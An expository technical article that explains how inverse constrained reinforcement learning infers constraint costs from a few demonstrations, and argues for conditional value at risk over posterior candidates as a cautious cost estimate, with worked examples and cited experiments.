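# Conditional value at risk as a cautious estimate of constraint costs learned from few demonstrations

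## Why do a few demonstrations leave the cost of a constraint uncertain?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods infer a constraint from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of an expert performing a task while obeying that constraint. Engineers use these methods when a rule is hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. A few demonstrations rarely determine such a constraint, but the learner must still assign a cost to behaviour it has never seen the expert try. One cautious estimate is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of the possibilities that remain open.

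### Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect as much reward as it can. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps a second tally. Each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ has a reward $r(s,a)$ and also a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$, which counts against the constraint, and a budget $\epsilon$ caps the total cost. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in the standard way:

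$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the randomness in the policy and the environment.

A budget of zero makes the constraint hard. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if the policy never incurs any, which rules out every state-action pair with a positive cost. A positive budget makes the constraint soft, so some runs may exceed the budget as long as the average stays within it. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a limit of 3 units of energy, which must hold in every run if the constraint is hard but only on average across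 runs if it is soft. Soft constraints suit highly random environments, where hardly any policy can reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

The scale of the cost is partly a convention. As Gaurav and colleagues note, multiplying the cost function and the budget by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged, so a learner can fix the budget in advance and infer only the costs. With a budget of zero, even the relative sizes of the costs don't matter, because any positive cost has the same effect. Demonstrations of a hard constraint can therefore show at most which state-action pairs are forbidden, not how bad each one is, which matters for any method that later averages costs.

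### From behaviour to a cost function

ICRL usually takes the reward as known because, as Gaurav and colleagues explain, it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both.

Liu and colleagues use a small example to show why replacing a constraint with a penalty in the reward transfers badly to new environments. A short path earns 10, a longer one earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. A penalty of 1.5 on the short path reproduces this behaviour, since it lowers the path's value to 8.5. In an environment where the longer path earns only 8, however, the penalised short path is worth more and the agent takes it, whereas an agent that had learned a constraint would still avoid it.

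The inference itself runs in a loop:

1. Train a policy to maximise reward while its cost, on the current estimate, stays within the budget.
2. Run the policy and compare its runs with the expert's.
3. Raise the cost of state-action pairs that the policy visits and the expert does not.
4. Repeat until the two sets of runs match.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it, which is missing from the simulator where the agent trains. An agent that starts without any cost estimate takes the lower bridge. Because the expert took the upper one, the algorithm raises the cost of the lower bridge, and the retrained policy switches to the upper bridge. The loop then stops, without the agent having learned that there is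 a lion.

Gaurav and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this loop converges to the expert's behaviour, provided that only one policy achieves the expert's reward. The theorem does not guarantee that the loop recovers the expert's constraint. The practical algorithm replaces one of the optimisation steps with an easier one, so the guarantee for behaviour no longer holds either, though the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

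To decide which constraint best explains the demonstrations, most ICRL methods use a maximum-entropy likelihood, which Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted from work on inferring rewards. The model assumes an expert who is good but noisy: among the runs that the constraint permits, the probability of a run grows exponentially with its reward. For a run $\tau$ and a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs,

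$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau') .$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the run avoids $C$ and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\beta$ measures how closely the expert optimises. The expert acts at random when $\beta$ is 0 and approaches perfect optimisation as $\beta$ grows without limit. The formula holds exactly only in deterministic environments. The probability of several independent demonstrations is the product of their individual probabilities.

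The rewards of the demonstrated runs are fixed, so $C$ affects the likelihood in only two ways. If a demonstration enters $C$, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise it rises as $Z(C)$ shrinks, and $Z(C)$ shrinks most when $C$ rules out runs with high reward. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the runs a reward-seeking agent would most probably have made, without ruling out any the expert made. On its own, this rule would forbid everything the expert did not demonstrate, so practical methods add a preference for small constraints.

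Listing forbidden pairs is hopeless when states are continuous. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network $\phi_\theta(s,a)$, with parameters $\theta$ and outputs between 0 and 1, to predict whether a pair is permitted, and take $1-\phi_\theta$ as the cost. Writing $\phi_\theta(\tau)$ for the product over a run, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(\tau^{(i)}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

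where the $\tau^{(i)}$ are the $N$ demonstrations and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy trained under the current cost. The expert term lowers the cost along demonstrated runs, and the policy term raises it along the policy's own runs. Where the two overlap they pull against each other, which slows learning, and once the policy behaves like the expert they cancel. A pair that neither the expert nor the policy visits appears in neither term. Its cost is whatever the network happens to extrapolate from elsewhere.

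### What the demonstrations leave open

Suppose the learner knew the expert's entire policy, not just a sample of runs. Yue and colleagues worked out how far that would determine the costs. They call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and they keep the feasible functions that make the fewest state-action pairs costlier than the expert's own behaviour. An action's reward advantage is the reward from taking it once and following the expert afterwards, minus the reward from following the expert throughout. For a hard constraint, or a soft one with an expert who does not randomise, this advantage places every action in one of three categories.

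- Actions the expert takes. They carry no extra cost: the expected total after such an action equals the expert's own expected total from that state.
- Untaken actions that would have earned more reward. A reward-maximising expert passed them up, and in this model only the constraint can explain that, so their expected total cost must exceed the expert's.
- Untaken actions that would have earned no more reward. The expert had no need of them whether or not the constraint allowed them, so their absence is weak evidence at best.

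Yue and colleagues give no extra cost to untaken actions that would have earned no more, because they are after the smallest explanation of the expert's behaviour. Nothing in the demonstrations shows these actions to be safe. And for the actions that must cost extra, the condition is only that the excess be positive; its size stays open. (Equal reward is an awkward border. In their informal discussion Yue and colleagues treat an equally rewarding route that departs from the expert's as a violation, while their formal result files it with the uninformative actions.)

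Yue and colleagues tested six exploration strategies in four small grid worlds. In two of the worlds, the overlap between the learned and the true constraint stopped increasing before they fully matched. The missing cells were forbidden, but the expert would have gained nothing by entering them. Scobee and Sastry had the same problem with 100 demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid. Their algorithm did not detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one would almost never have made that move anyway.

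Even when the learner finds a constraint, it can be unclear what it has recovered. An expert may avoid a state because the constraint forbids it, or because every way out of it leads to a violation, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) examines whether a learner ever recovers the constraint the expert had in mind. The backward reachable tube in the title is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

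All of this would be true even with unlimited data. Having only a few demonstrations adds a simpler problem, since some of the absent actions are permissible and just did not come up.

A short calculation shows roughly how large this uncertainty is. Suppose there are two routes to a goal, and the demonstrations show only one. Two candidate constraints are equally likely at the start, one that forbids the unseen route and one that permits it. If the route is forbidden, every demonstration avoids it. If it is permitted and the expert would use it in a share $p$ of runs, then $N$ demonstrations all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each constraint after seeing the demonstrations. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$, the difference in reward between the routes determines $p$.

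| Reward of the unseen route | Share of runs using it, if permitted | Chance it is permitted after 3 demonstrations | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 higher | 90% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Equal | 50% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2.2 lower | 10% | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| 4.6 lower | 1% | 49% | 47% | 43% |

Three demonstrations that avoid a route are ample evidence of a constraint if the route would have earned more reward, but even thirty barely change the odds if it would have earned much less. In the borderline case above, where both routes earn equal reward, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of demonstrations, because a noisy expert who was free to use both routes would soon have used both.

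Scobee and Sastry found that, in their grid world, the share of inferred constraints that were false fell as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a lax rule for when to stop adding constraints, the algorithm could match the demonstrated behaviour very closely even when a high share of its constraints were false, so a close match did not show that the constraints were correct. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells, and it also marked three unrelated cells.

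### Missing data, chance, and the price of each mistake

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment or the policy and remains even when the learner knows the constraint exactly. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ICRL has to deal with both and that earlier methods handled at most one.

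Suppose the merging car has learned from five drivers, all merging on a dry road. It now has to merge in the rain, into a gap that would have been acceptable in the dry. The uncertainty about whether that gap is acceptable in the rain is epistemic, because experienced drivers know the answer and a few demonstrations in the rain would remove much of the uncertainty. The uncertainty about whether the driver behind will brake suddenly is aleatoric. A thousand demonstrations would give a better estimate of how often drivers brake suddenly, but would not show whether this driver will.

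The expectation in the CMDP formula accounts for aleatoric uncertainty by averaging cost over everything that might happen under one given cost function. To represent epistemic uncertainty about which cost function is the true one, a learner also needs a posterior over candidate constraints, each of which gives the same policy a different expected cost.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so a learner can sometimes reduce it by collecting more. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that picks the expert's start and goal positions to make the demonstrations as informative as possible about the constraint. When the expert's time is short or the data is old, the learner has to act on the data it has, and it matters whether it overestimates or underestimates the constraint's cost.

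A policy may break the true constraint if the cost estimate is too low, and it gives up reward it could safely have had if the estimate is too high. The usual argument for leaning towards caution is that, in the settings that motivate ICRL, a collision is worse than a slow merge. This argument depends on the stakes and does not hold everywhere. Xu and Liu warn that too much conservatism makes it harder to accumulate reward.

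Optimisation is a second reason. A policy trained to maximise reward goes where reward is high and estimated cost is low, including some places where the estimate is wrong. Training corrects many of these errors, because when the policy strays from the expert's path, training raises the estimated cost of wherever it went. This protection ends when the task changes. Anwar and colleagues present transfer to new agents and new rewards as a main attraction of learned constraints, but an action that earned no extra reward in the training task, and so never acquired a cost, may earn a high reward in the next one. Overestimates can persist even during training, because the policy avoids the actions concerned and so its own runs never provide evidence for lowering their cost.

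The plain average over candidate constraints doesn't account for this uncertainty. Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the averaged constraint is not guaranteed to be at least as strict as the true one. In the earlier example, if taking the route that would have earned 2.2 less costs 1 when it is forbidden and 0 when it is permitted, its average cost after three demonstrations is 0.58. A policy with a budget of 0.6 may therefore take that route every time, even though there is a 58% chance that the true constraint forbids it.

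## Why estimate the cost by averaging the worst cases?

The average cost of 0.58 in the last example could never actually occur. Taking the route a thousand times incurs a total cost of 1,000 if the true constraint forbids it and 0 if the constraint permits it. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, argues that expectations suit long-running operations whose ups and downs even out, but seem "generally ridiculous" for constraints such as the safety of a structure. His objection clearly applies to doubt about the constraint, because the same candidate is true in every run, so the costs don't even out over repeated runs.

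Planning for the worst candidate constraint is too cautious. Rockafellar points out that it may leave few or no acceptable choices, as when an engineer looks for a building that would survive any conceivable earthquake. A learner with few demonstrations is in a similar position, since almost everything the expert did not do is forbidden by at least one candidate constraint. An ICRL method that keeps only the most likely constraint, on the other hand, makes no allowance for that constraint being wrong.

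CVaR lies between the average and the worst case, and the tail level α sets how close it comes to each.

### Two measures of the tail

Let $X$ be the expected cost of a policy, which takes a different value under each candidate constraint. The value at risk is the cost at the edge of the worst share α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

CVaR is the average cost over the worst α share of the probability. Computing it means ranking the candidates from highest to lowest cost, going down the list until their probabilities add up to α, and averaging the costs with those probabilities as weights. If the last candidate takes the total past α, only the part of its probability needed to reach α counts. The probability that the cost exceeds this average is at most α.

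Suppose the posterior contains ten equally likely candidate constraints, the budget is 1, and three routes lead to the goal. A route's cost might be the number of forbidden cells it crosses. The expert demonstrated route A, so its cost is zero under every candidate.

| Route | Reward | Cost under the ten candidates | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | VaR, α = 0.2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
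| A | 6 | 0 under all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 under six, 1 under three, 2 under one | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 0 under eight, 5 under two | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5 |
| Best route within the budget | | | C | B | A | C | A |

At α = 0.5, the five worst costs of route B are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1.0. At α = 0.2, only the 2 and one of the 1s remain, and the average is 1.5. A learner that uses the mean therefore takes route C, one that uses CVaR at α = 0.5 takes B, and one that uses CVaR at α = 0.2 takes A. Moving from C to B, or from B to A, gives up 2 units of reward and lowers the chance of exceeding the budget, which is 20% for C, 10% for B and zero for A.

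VaR at α = 0.2 gives route C a cost of 0, because eight of the ten candidates permit the route and VaR depends only on the cost where the worst fifth begins. Route C would still score 0 if its cost under the other two candidates were 5,000. VaR even ranks C as safer than B, although C has a 20% chance of costing five times the budget. VaR is also unstable here, since its value for route C jumps from 0 to 5 as soon as α drops below 0.2. CVaR has no such jump, rising from 4.8 at α = 0.21 to 5 at α = 0.2.

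All the uncertainty in this example is epistemic. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) defines the two measures in the same way for an agent that is uncertain about its model of the environment. It averages over chance within each model and then looks at the tail across models. The formulas work for any kind of uncertainty. For example, *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to the spread of rewards over the states and actions that a policy visits, where nothing has to be inferred from demonstrations.

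### The minimum formula

Sorting the candidates is easy for three fixed routes but awkward inside an optimisation, because the order changes whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed the sorting. In terms of the tail level, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

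where $(X-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold $\eta$, or 0 if it doesn't. Raising $\eta$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and takes off $P(X>\eta)/\alpha$ times as much from the second. The total therefore keeps falling until the probability of exceeding $\eta$ has dropped to α, which happens at the VaR.

For route B at α = 0.2, a threshold of 0 gives 0 + 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, a threshold of 1 gives 1 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.5, and a threshold of 2 gives 2. The minimum, 1.5, is the CVaR, and the threshold that achieves it, 1, is the VaR. For route C, every threshold from 0 to 5 gives the same minimum of 5. When several thresholds achieve the minimum, Rockafellar and Uryasev take the smallest as the VaR, so route C has a VaR of 0.

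Their 1999 paper assumes that costs vary continuously. With a finite list of candidates, two definitions that sound equivalent to CVaR can give the wrong value. For route B at α = 0.2, the average of all costs at or above the VaR is 1.25, because it includes all three 1s, and the average of the costs strictly above the VaR is 2. The correct value is 1.5, which weights the VaR of 1 and the cost of 2 equally. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, describe CVaR in general as a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions built from scenarios or finite samples, which is how a posterior over constraints is usually represented.

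Notation differs between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev index the measures by the share of outcomes outside the tail, while Lee and colleagues use the share inside it, so 0.95 in the first notation is 0.05 in the second.

### An adversary with a limited say

CVaR also has a dual form, which writes the same number as a maximum. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$ and gives the policy a cost $x_i$, then

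$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{q}\sum_i q_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\;\; \sum_i q_i = 1 .$$

An imaginary adversary redistributes the probabilities to make the policy's expected cost as high as possible, but cannot multiply any candidate's probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.2, the probability of each of the ten candidates can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5, so the adversary assigns 0.5 to each of the two worst. For route B, this gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, as before.

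The adversary may leave the probabilities unchanged, so CVaR is never below the mean. A smaller α loosens the limits on the adversary, so CVaR never decreases as α falls. When α is at most the probability of the worst candidate, the adversary can put all the weight on that candidate, and CVaR equals the maximum. In the example, this happens at α = 0.1 for B and already at α = 0.2 for C. Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) analyse how quickly CVaR approaches the worst case in general, and how much decisions based on CVaR differ from those based on the worst case.

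The dual form also implies that a policy whose CVaR is within the budget would keep its average cost within the budget even if the posterior understated some candidates' probabilities by a factor of up to 1/α. This protection doesn't extend to candidates with zero probability, since multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. It therefore doesn't cover a true constraint that is missing from the list of candidates, whatever the tail level.

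Keeping CVaR within the budget also keeps VaR within it, since VaR is never larger than CVaR. If the posterior is right, the probability that the policy exceeds the budget under the true constraint is then at most α. The actual probability can be much lower. For example, route B passes at α = 0.5 and has a 10% chance of exceeding the budget.

The choice of tail level α makes no difference for a hard constraint. With a budget of zero, constraining the mean, CVaR or maximum requires zero cost under every candidate with nonzero probability. The choice matters only if the designer allows a positive budget, or at least a small tolerance.

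Even with a positive budget, CVaR sometimes has the same effect as keeping the mean and lowering the budget. If a route costs 1 when the constraint forbids it and 0 otherwise, its CVaR is the probability that it is forbidden divided by α, capped at 1. The route with an average cost of 0.58 therefore scores 1 at any α of 0.58 or less and fails the budget of 0.6, but a designer could also have rejected it by keeping the mean and cutting the budget to 0.5. CVaR can separate routes that the mean cannot when the candidates disagree about how large the cost is. A route that costs 1 under five of the ten candidates has the same mean as route B, so no budget on the mean can separate them. At α = 0.2 it scores 1.0 and B scores 1.5, so a CVaR budget between those scores accepts it and rejects B.

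### Costs that add up

A familiar alternative is to add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean as a safety margin. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that both VaR and CVaR reduce to this rule when losses are normally distributed. At α = 0.2, the margin is 0.84 standard deviations for VaR and 1.40 for CVaR, so the choice among the three methods makes little difference when the uncertainty is bell-shaped.

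A posterior from few demonstrations is rarely bell-shaped. Many undemonstrated routes resemble route C, with no cost under most candidates and a large cost under a few. The mean plus 1.40 standard deviations is 1.44 for route B, close to its CVaR of 1.5, but 3.8 for route C, well below its CVaR of 5. The rule can also reject a route that never costs more than one it accepts. With a margin of one standard deviation, a route that costs 1 under all ten candidates scores 1 and passes the budget. A route that costs 1 under nine candidates and nothing under the tenth scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and fails, because the chance of a lower cost raises the standard deviation.

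Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that exclude this kind of result, and called a measure with all four coherent. Stated for costs, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy costs no more than another under every candidate, its score is no higher.
- Translation: adding a certain cost of 1 raises the score by 1.
- Scaling: doubling every cost doubles the score.
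- Subadditivity: the score of two costs added together is at most the sum of their separate scores.

The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not monotonic, and VaR is not subadditive. The mean, the maximum and CVaR have all four properties of coherence, so requiring coherence rules out some measures but doesn't determine how cautious the estimate should be.

Subadditivity matters most for constraint costs because they accumulate over a run. Suppose a journey has twenty legs, and there are twenty equally likely candidate constraints, each of which forbids a different leg at a cost of 1. At α = 0.05, every leg has a VaR of 0, since 95% of the candidates permit it. A designer who checked each leg separately would approve them all, yet the whole journey is certain to break the constraint once. Heath, a co-author of *Coherent Measures of Risk*, described the same defect for banks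 in a talk with the same title: a firm cannot use VaR to divide a risk limit among its activities. It can use CVaR, because if the CVaRs of the legs add up to no more than the budget, the CVaR of the journey is also within the budget.

The sum of the legs' CVaRs is never lower than the CVaR of the whole journey, but it can be far higher. At α = 0.05, each leg has a CVaR of 1, so the 20 legs add up to 20, whereas the whole journey has a CVaR of 1. Adding the legs' scores assumes that each leg's own worst candidate is true, but only one candidate can be true. A learner avoids this overestimate by applying CVaR to the total cost of the run.

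Not everyone in finance accepts subadditivity. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* (2008) examines how much capital regulators should require insurers to hold, and finds that a subadditive rule can increase the risk of a shortfall when two firms merge. It defends VaR as the most efficient requirement at a given confidence level. The argument depends on capital absorbing losses, so that a lower risk score for the merged firm leaves less capital to absorb them. An estimated constraint cost does not absorb losses, and the learner compares it with a fixed budget, so the objection has little force here.

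### VaR and CVaR in learning from demonstrations

Tail measures were first used in this field for the related problem of inferring an expert's reward. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) wanted a robot to estimate, from a handful of demonstrations, how badly its policy might do. Their method draws candidate reward functions from the posterior, computes how far the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible under each one, and takes the VaR of these shortfalls, with a margin for sampling error. The uncertainty is epistemic, as it is for constraints, but the candidates are rewards, so the results apply to constraint costs only by analogy.

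A companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), presents value at risk (VaR) as a compromise between the expected performance, which is much less conservative, and a worst-case bound, which is overly sensitive to extreme rewards that may not fit the demonstrations.

A simulated driving task shows this hypersensitivity. The learner received one 100-step demonstration of a car changing lanes at random without hitting anything or leaving the road. It then had to rank three policies by their possible shortfall.

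| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | VaR bound, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, disregards cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, aims at cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last because it assumes the reward that most heavily penalises the largest difference from the demonstration, and the largest difference is that the safe policy keeps to one lane. The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly because the posterior gives little probability to a driver who cares about lanes but not collisions. A worst case that ignores probabilities can be misleading as well as strict, at least when it covers every conceivable reward. The maximum in the three-route example is less extreme because it includes only candidates that the posterior still supports.

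Brown and Niekum also tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds. The VaR bound at α = 0.05 exceeded the true shortfall by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. Across these tests, it was a valid upper bound 98% of the time. An earlier theoretical guarantee that does not use a posterior overshot by 143 with one demonstration, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the VaR bound's result from one.

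These figures come from demonstrations without mistakes. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time and the learner assumed near-perfect skill, the VaR bound often fell below the true shortfall. A confidence parameter sets the assumed skill, as $\beta$ does in the maximum-entropy model. Values above 1 and up to 10 kept the bound accurate, but a value of 50 made the learner treat the demonstrator's errors as preferences. A different tail measure would not fix this, because the error is in the posterior.

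The same paper mentions CVaR as a possible replacement for VaR, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) made the change in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They give two reasons besides VaR's lack of coherence. The first is that VaR ignores rare catastrophes beyond its edge, as with route C. The second is that finding the policy with the best VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Brown and Niekum had improved a policy's VaR only by changing one action at a time and keeping whichever change helped most. CVaR is convex, and the minimum formula turns the search for the best policy into a linear program, at least when the states are finite and the dynamics are known. They solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a personal computer.

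Brown and colleagues tried the method on a small grid of white and red cells. A single demonstration suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much. It also did not cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out led through red. From there, the policy that was best on average took the shortcut. When the learner minimised the tail of its shortfall relative to the demonstrator, at α = 0.05, it avoided red altogether. When it used the tail of the plain return instead, it crossed one red cell, because some candidate rewards penalised white cells too, which made a long detour over white risky as well.

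The same tail level can therefore produce opposite behaviour, depending on what is averaged. ICRL is closer to the comparison with the demonstrator, since the expert's actions carry no extra cost. Brown and colleagues judged the policies by their returns across the same posterior used for optimisation, without fixing a true reward. Their comparison shows that the optimisation works as intended, but not whether the cautious policy would have been better under the true reward.

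## Which uncertainty does the tail cover, and where does its distribution come from?

Papers that report a CVaR of cost take the tail of at least three different distributions, and the tail level only sets how much of the chosen distribution to average. In one of these cases, a shortage of demonstrations does not raise the estimate, so a policy can satisfy a strict CVaR limit and still have no protection against a badly learned constraint.

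### Chance, doubt, or both

Write $C_c(\tau)$ for the total cost of a run $\tau$ under a candidate constraint $c$. The three quantities are:

- The run tail, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ of $C_{\hat c}(\tau)$ over random runs $\tau$. The learner settles on a single cost function $\hat c$ and looks at the worst share of runs under it.
- The candidate tail, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ of $\mathbb{E}_\tau[C_c(\tau)]$ over candidates $c$. The learner averages over chance under each candidate, then looks at the worst share of candidates. The three routes in the previous section used this version.
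- The pooled tail, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ of $C_c(\tau)$ over candidates and runs together. The learner draws a candidate from the posterior, draws a run, and looks at the worst share of all such pairs.

Suppose a car sometimes touches the grass verge, and α is 0.25. The average cost is 1 in every row of this table, and the run tail uses the posterior average as its single cost function.

| How often the car touches the verge, and what that costs | Run tail | Candidate tail | Pooled tail |
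|---|---|---|---|
| Every run; costs 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of runs; costs 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Every run; costs 0 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half of runs; costs 0 or 4, equally likely | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The run tail is 1 in the third row, although there is a 50% chance that every run costs 2, because it reflects only randomness between runs. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) point out in *RACER* that the cautious estimate in WCSAC, an algorithm for costs that the agent already observes, covers only aleatoric uncertainty. Applying such an algorithm to a learned cost function does not make its estimate cover uncertainty about that function.

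The candidate tail fits the usual form of the constraint best, because the budget in a CMDP caps the expected cost. As demonstrations accumulate and the posterior concentrates on the true constraint, the candidate tail falls to the true expected cost, and the learner solves the ordinary CMDP. The pooled tail falls only to the run tail. In the second row, where the constraint is known with certainty, the pooled tail is 2, so a learner with a budget of 1 would reject a policy that the CMDP allows.

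The pooled tail is never below the candidate tail, because averaging within each candidate lets low-cost runs offset high-cost ones before the learner looks for the worst cases. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of a cost of 100 has an expected cost of 1, so it has the same effect on the candidate tail as a policy that costs 1 every time. A designer who cares about the difference needs the pooled tail, or a separate limit on the run tail.

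Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that guarding against uncertainty about the model should come before guarding against randomness in outcomes. They write that in applications such as autonomous driving, the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. For most of the paper they express caution through a curved utility function instead of CVaR, but they still have to choose which uncertainty it covers. The agent becomes averse to randomness if the function is applied to the return of each run, and to uncertainty about the model if it is applied to each model's expected return.

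Their experiments give little support for either choice. In a grid world, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one. In an option-pricing task, the agent that maximised the candidate tail of its return and the agent with the mildest curved utility were both overly cautious, while agents with 10 and 100 times the latter's risk aversion behaved much like an ordinary learner. Risk aversion alone can't explain that order, so the result may reflect the difficulty of the optimisation more than CVaR itself. In both tasks the agent was unsure about the environment, not about a constraint.

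### When models disagree

A common way to represent doubt is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same problem. Suppose that, for the same run, one model assigns all its probability to a cost of 0 and another to a cost of 4. Each model's CVaR is its own prediction, so the two CVaRs at α = 0.5 average 2, the same as the mean. If the learner pools the predictions first, the distribution has half its probability at 0 and half at 4. The worst half is all 4s, so the CVaR is 4.

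The minimum formula from the previous section explains the difference. For model $i$, let $f_i(\eta) = \eta + \mathbb{E}[(X_i-\eta)_+]/\alpha$, where $X_i$ is the cost it predicts. Then

$$\min_\eta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N f_i(\eta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \min_\eta f_i(\eta).$$

The left side is the CVaR of the pooled distribution, which uses one threshold for all $N$ models. The right side is the average of the models' separate CVaRs, each computed with the best threshold for that model. The gap between the two sides is the amount that pooling adds to the estimate because the models disagree.

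Stachowicz and Levine use this gap to train a car to drive fast off road with fewer crashes. Their system, RACER, has an ensemble in which each model predicts a whole distribution of returns. The spread within one model represents chance, and disagreement between models represents missing data. The car maximises the CVaR of the pooled returns, where the bad tail is the low end, so pooling lowers the estimate instead of raising it. (Their printed proof treats the pooled distribution as a weighted sum of the models' outcomes, which is a different object, but the inequality above gives the same result.)

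They also show that the gap is at most the average distance between each model's tail and the pooled tail. In random tests the two quantities rose and fell together, but models can disagree without producing a gap. Suppose one model predicts a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other predicts 0 or 3 with equal probability. At α = 0.5 their CVaRs are 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The worst half of the pooled distribution contains equal parts of 1 and 3, so its CVaR is also 2. The gap is zero because a threshold of 1 is optimal for both models.

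Shortly before the car rolled over in one simulated run, only one model in the ensemble predicted that it might. The mean return stayed high, while the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 dropped sharply.

Over 250,000 steps of simulated training, RACER had far fewer failures than soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximises average return plus a bonus for varied actions. A failure means that the car rolls over or the two-legged "cheetah" robot falls.

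| Failures during training | Car, flat ground | Car, bumpy ground | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 363 | 152 |
| RACER without its epistemic part | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |

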